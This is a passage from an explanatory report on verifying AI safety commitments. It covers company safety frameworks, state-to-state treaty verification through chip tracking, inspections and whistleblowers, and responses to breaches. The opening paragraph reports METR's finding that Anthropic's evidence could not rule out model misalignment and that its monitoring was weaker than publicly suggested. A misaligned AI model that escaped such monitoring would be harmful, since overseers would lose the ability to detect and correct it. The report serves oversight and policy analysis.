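METR also called the evidence in the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators the unredacted text. It is to Anthropic's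 credit that the public could read METR's conclusion.

Neither the company nor METR put a number on "low". A regulator deciding whether the next model could be used internally would have an honest expert opinion, but no agreed standard for judging whether that opinion was good enough.

### Five questions for any promise

To check whether a government or company has kept a promise, a reader can ask what the text requires, who must do it, by when, what evidence would show that they did it, and what happens if they don't. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is a good one to practise on because it is one of the few with a deadline.

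1. **Wording.** Signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". A page of general principles about fairness and privacy would not count. The framework was also meant to demonstrate how the company had met its other Seoul commitments, such as setting thresholds for intolerable risk.
2. **Duty-holder.** Each of the 20 companies is responsible for itself. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but did not promise that the companies would keep them.
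3. **Deadline.** The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Companies that joined after May 2024 had less time to prepare.
4. **Evidence.** Anyone can look for the document on the company's website and check an archived copy for the date. Whether the company follows it is a separate question that needs inside access.
5. **Consequence.** The text has none. It sets up no body to check the frameworks and no procedure for removing a company from the list.

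If publication is the only test, eleven companies kept the promise on time or within a few weeks, and eight had not kept it by the end of 2025. xAI is the borderline case. It published a draft on time that dealt with severe risks, but it had not yet committed to following a document it still called a draft. Whether xAI kept the promise in February or in August depends on whether the draft counts.

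The verdict changes if the judge also applies the rest of the first answer, which required the twelve companies to show how they met the other commitments. SaferAI found that almost none had said which capabilities would make them pause, so on this reading most of the twelve kept the promise only in part. Because two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same company from the same document, anyone who publishes a compliance score should state which sentence the score refers to.

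The same questions will apply to the White House Accord on 1 January 2027. The accord is clear about who must act and by when, and its wording requires each company to have hired an external auditor. Compliance will be hard to verify, because the companies have not agreed to publish the auditor's name, the contract or the findings. A journalist could still ask all six companies who their auditor is, what the auditor may examine and when the first report is due.

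## Checking that other states comply

A government cannot find out what a rival's army is training in its data centres just by asking. If two governments promise to avoid a dangerous kind of training, each has to worry that the other will carry on in secret and pull ahead. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published in AI Frontiers, quotes Vice President Vance raising this problem when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause if America did: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

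The worry that other states will cheat has a historical basis. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust between the US and China over AI, including accusations of theft. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

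A promise must be specific before anyone can check it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, makes this point and looks at how to turn broad goals into checkable claims (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). For example, inspectors could check that no declared data centre ran a training job above 10^25 FLOP last year, but not that AI "remains under human control" across a whole country.

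### What outsiders can see

The table ranks what another state could observe, from the most visible to the least.

| What to observe | Visibility from outside | Secrets a closer check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | High | Location and rough size |
| Electricity use | High, if utilities share records | When the computers are busy |
| Chips | Medium: few factories make them, but small clusters are hard to find | A country's total computing power, including its military's |
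| Research staff | Medium: people publish and change jobs | Private lives, and trade secrets that come up in interviews |
| Models in use | High for public models, low for internal ones | Users' questions and documents |
| Training runs | Low | Code, data and the model itself |

Unfortunately, the most important commitments are in the bottom two rows of the table, where checking compliance would expose the most information. A state that let a rival examine its training runs might give away the model it was trying to protect.

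### Finding the chips

The cheapest method is a *declaration*, in which each state lists its large data centres, their chips and its planned training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes one version, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before providing them. The board's independent scientists consider this technically feasible. But the rental company's check would miss developers that own their chips, and states can leave data centres or training runs out of their declarations.

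Other states can compare a register of chips with what the factories have produced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even if states traced 99% of all chips, the missing 202,000 would be enough for 20 data centres of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it limited its search to large sites.

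Satellite images can help locate data centres without the observed country's permission. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power drawn by about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four below that size. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public study, but they would need to find much smaller sites, because one with only 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's training cap in about 12 days.

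Electricity records are available wherever utilities cooperate. AI training draws a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some scientific computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other activity as AI training. The records are therefore useful for choosing which sites to investigate, but not for accusing anyone of a violation.

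New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This tracking would not help states find the millions of chips already sold.

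States could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds.

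Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new and not invasive, while remote video inspection is better established and more invasive. The timing check shows only where a chip is, so states need other methods to learn what it is doing.

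### Confirming what the chips are doing

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras. Ansari rates this method as ready now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

Its main weakness is that computation is invisible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, arguing that although many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, more physical access can often make up for their absence. For example, inspectors who can't tell what a cluster is computing can at least confirm that it is switched off.

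Other methods aim to show how chips are used without revealing the model. They rely on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one number in the file would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre produces commitments for the code, data and models that the chips use.
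2. The developer later sends the files to a neutral data centre that the states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. The computers run an agreed test, such as whether the training run stayed below a limit.
5. The states receive the result but never see the files.

A Lawfare article explains why this could satisfy a rival, who would know that the correct test had run on the correct data.

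The commitments could come from the AI chips or from separate devices attached to them. Some chips already have a security feature called confidential computing that could produce them, but Ansari reports that it doesn't yet work across the many chips in a frontier training run. Meters built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Rivals would also suspect each other's chips of having hidden functions, and nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

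Separate devices can be simpler, so both sides could examine them or build them together. Harack and colleagues think a few months of focused work might be enough to develop some of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. This would produce raw evidence of how the chips were used, but only in data centres that inspectors already knew about.

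### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says they are relatively simple but their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 63% with 500 staff, but only 4% with 20. The chances would be much lower in a country that imprisons whistleblowers, which is why some proposals include asylum for whistleblowers' families.

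### Checking a ban on research

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on such research, especially inside countries that had signed it. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, lists 28 methods. Five of them, including educating researchers, make violations less likely but don't detect them.

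Scher comments on privacy and the risk of abuse but does not score each method. The table sorts all 28 methods by how much access each would probably require, which is a rough guide to how intrusive it is.

| Purpose | Little access | Moderate access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | Whistleblower channels; leaders' public statements | Interviews | Intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; search warrants; lie detection; sting operations |
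| Monitoring declared organisations | Researcher education; signed statements from several employees; tests of finished models | Records on request; registration of research plans; review before publication; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; automated code review | Resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces |
| Monitoring declared chips | – | Classifying chip activity; allowing only approved models | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring what people ask models to do |
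| Stopping the spread of dangerous knowledge | Protecting algorithms and data; protecting models that can do AI research | – | Preventing the development of such models |

Research is hard to detect because it can need very little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers had created about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, so inspectors are more likely to notice that stage.

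The number of people to monitor is more manageable, probably tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, since most people and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative.

The paper concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. It rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find them, and automated review of code and model use as the best way to monitor declared organisations. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban. A signatory could probably show what its known laboratories were doing if it accepted close surveillance, but it could not prove that it had no secret laboratories.

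Automating AI research would make violations harder to detect. A secret project today needs skilled researchers, any of whom might report it. If AI systems take over the research, the project will mainly need chips, and whistleblowers will be much less useful. Scher also warns that governments could use their monitoring powers for political repression, so a country might reasonably reject some verification methods even if they worked.

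### What five inspections can find

Suppose a state is hiding a violation and each inspection has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that five independent inspections all miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%. With three inspections that chance is about 66%, and with ten it is about 97%.

These figures are too optimistic if the inspections tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all violations take place at declared sites, where each inspection has a 60% chance of finding them, and half at secret sites that inspectors never visit. A single inspection still has a 30% chance on average. But five inspections find the violation just under half the time, and more visits to the declared sites can't raise the chance above 50%. Inspectors who use the same faulty instrument, or whose hosts always know when they are coming, have a similar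 problem.

Using different methods to check compliance makes them less likely to fail together. A faulty power meter, for example, does not make an employee less likely to report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, two kinds of attached device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Some of these can still fail together. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if the staff are loyal, and neither kind of attached device provides information about chips that inspectors haven't found.

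False alarms are the other complication. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites five times each, two sites are in violation, and each visit to a compliant site has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

| When inspectors accuse a site | Chance of catching each violator | Innocent sites accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarm in five visits | 83% | About 22 | 7% |
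| After two alarms in five visits | 47% | About 2 | 30% |

Under the first rule, about 13 of every 14 accusations would be wrong, and governments would soon stop taking them seriously. The second rule avoids most false accusations but misses more than half of violators. A better approach is to investigate by a different method after one alarm, and to accuse a state only if that method also finds evidence of a violation.

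### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Those states must declare their material, and inspectors measure it, seal it, watch it with cameras and take samples. Many states have also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

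The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects civilian chemical plants as well as military sites, which sets a precedent for inspecting private industry. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. A government may fear that finding nothing would embarrass it, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

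Both agencies have missed serious violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check declared material. In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. In 2017, the chemical weapons inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. About five months later, a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain held Russia responsible.

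Inspectors have also had successes. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then opened its records, which let the IAEA confirm that it had given up the programme. In 1992, inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match its declaration. North Korea refused a further inspection the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, so a correct finding was not enough to stop it.

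AI differs from these weapons in ways that mostly make inspection harder:

- **Copying.** Inspectors can weigh plutonium and put it under seal. If they watch a company delete a forbidden model, there may still be a copy in another country.
- **Traces.** Particles of uranium can remain in a building for years. A training run leaves no comparable residue, so inspectors who arrive late depend on logs that someone chose to keep.
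- **Private and civilian work.** The same chips can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors would mostly visit companies with valuable secrets, and only rarely weapons factories.
- **Speed.** The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to cover the same capability. Inspectors would then need to find much smaller sites.

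States cannot easily make advanced chips in secret, which makes compliance easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret production to remain difficult for the next few years.

### Who would do the checking

In the September 2026 Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". The phrase does not specify whether the institution would employ inspectors or only help states check one another. The leaders also want it to build on existing international mechanisms, so it need not be a new agency with its own laboratories.

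*Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four linked institutions. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would oversee that regulation. A chip agreement would be the counterpart of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would develop frontier AI. China would have little reason to accept the partnership, and might see the other three institutions as ways to protect it.

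The United States and China could instead verify each other's compliance directly, as Washington and Moscow did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This would avoid a dispute over who ran the agency. But other countries would have to trust the findings of two governments that might both prefer to hide a problem.

The US government has rejected global governance of AI, but it does not necessarily object to verification. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. A bilateral arrangement with China would fit the US position better than a UN agency.

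China is more supportive of international bodies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI development and governance. The proposal did not include foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, so it does not show that China would accept verification.

Smaller states have the most to gain from a common agency because they can't afford their own satellites and specialists. Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and South Africa signed the Call, and the last two have given up nuclear weapons. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it represents the whole world. Small states might still resist a system like the NPT, under which five nuclear powers face much lighter inspection duties than everyone else. The draft treaty would give the United States and China vetoes, which could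 create a similar inequality.

### What happens after a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what states should do once they detect a violation. Negotiators would have to settle this in advance, because inspections would do little to deter a state that expects no consequences.

Private consultation is a sensible first step, since many alarms will be false. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that appeared to break a treaty on missile defence. The United States raised it privately and then publicly, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. That was a success by arms control standards, but six years would be far too long for AI. An agreement could require an explanation or an inspection within, say, ten days, and treat a refusal as evidence of a breach.

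*Publicity* about a violation requires few resources and can warn other states. But to be believed, a government may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and it may then lose that source. Publicity also works better against a company that needs customers than against a secret military project.

*Loss of market access* would give the public finding more force. If governments tied access to the Paris principles, as President Macron suggests, they could shut out a developer that broke them. A company that earned a tenth of its $20 billion annual revenue in those countries would lose $2 billion a year, more than three times the $600 million maximum fine under the EU's rules for frontier models. Mottley wants the conditions of sale to give buyers a similar power to cut off a model. But the Paris text does not appoint anyone to decide whether a developer has broken the principles, and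 losing market access would not deter a state's secret laboratory that sells nothing.

*Export controls* could deny a violator new chips or the equipment to make them. The United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some country-wide bans. China could respond to new controls by restricting its exports of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need.

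*Sanctions* are the harshest of these measures. Scher and colleagues include them in their draft treaty, along with visa bans. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on most countries, but the United States and China can each veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a partial solution. A single participant could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, although Russia and China disputed the result. The United States and China would have to agree to such a rule before either was accused. The other members would still have to be willing to give up trade with a very large economy.

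### Impossible, or nearly ready?

Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about whether it is feasible to build verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic estimated that producing it at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

Verification cannot provide certainty, because no inspector can prove that a large country has no hidden cluster of a few dozen chips. But governments have signed arms treaties without certainty. Harack and colleagues recall that US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The treaty only had to make cheating difficult and risky enough to deter it. For AI, this is realistic if the forbidden activity needs tens of thousands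 of chips, but much less realistic if it needs 16.

The simpler verification methods are nearly ready. States could exchange declarations, study satellite images, invite inspectors and protect whistleblowers within months if they wanted to. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify detailed rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around monitoring devices built into chips or attached to them until researchers solve several open problems. Ansari's estimate for meters built into chips totals five and a half to eight years, so a programme begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

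Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years of effort, because militaries will not let rivals inspect those systems. The best-known understandings on AI between the United States and China concern human control of military decisions, so they would be hard to check.

Governments can test verification technology before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for wider agreements. Such a trial would show how often the location checks fail and how much they cost. But if the United States designed the system alone to keep chips out of China, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust it later. A joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre, with no military work at either, would produce less data but might be more useful to negotiators.
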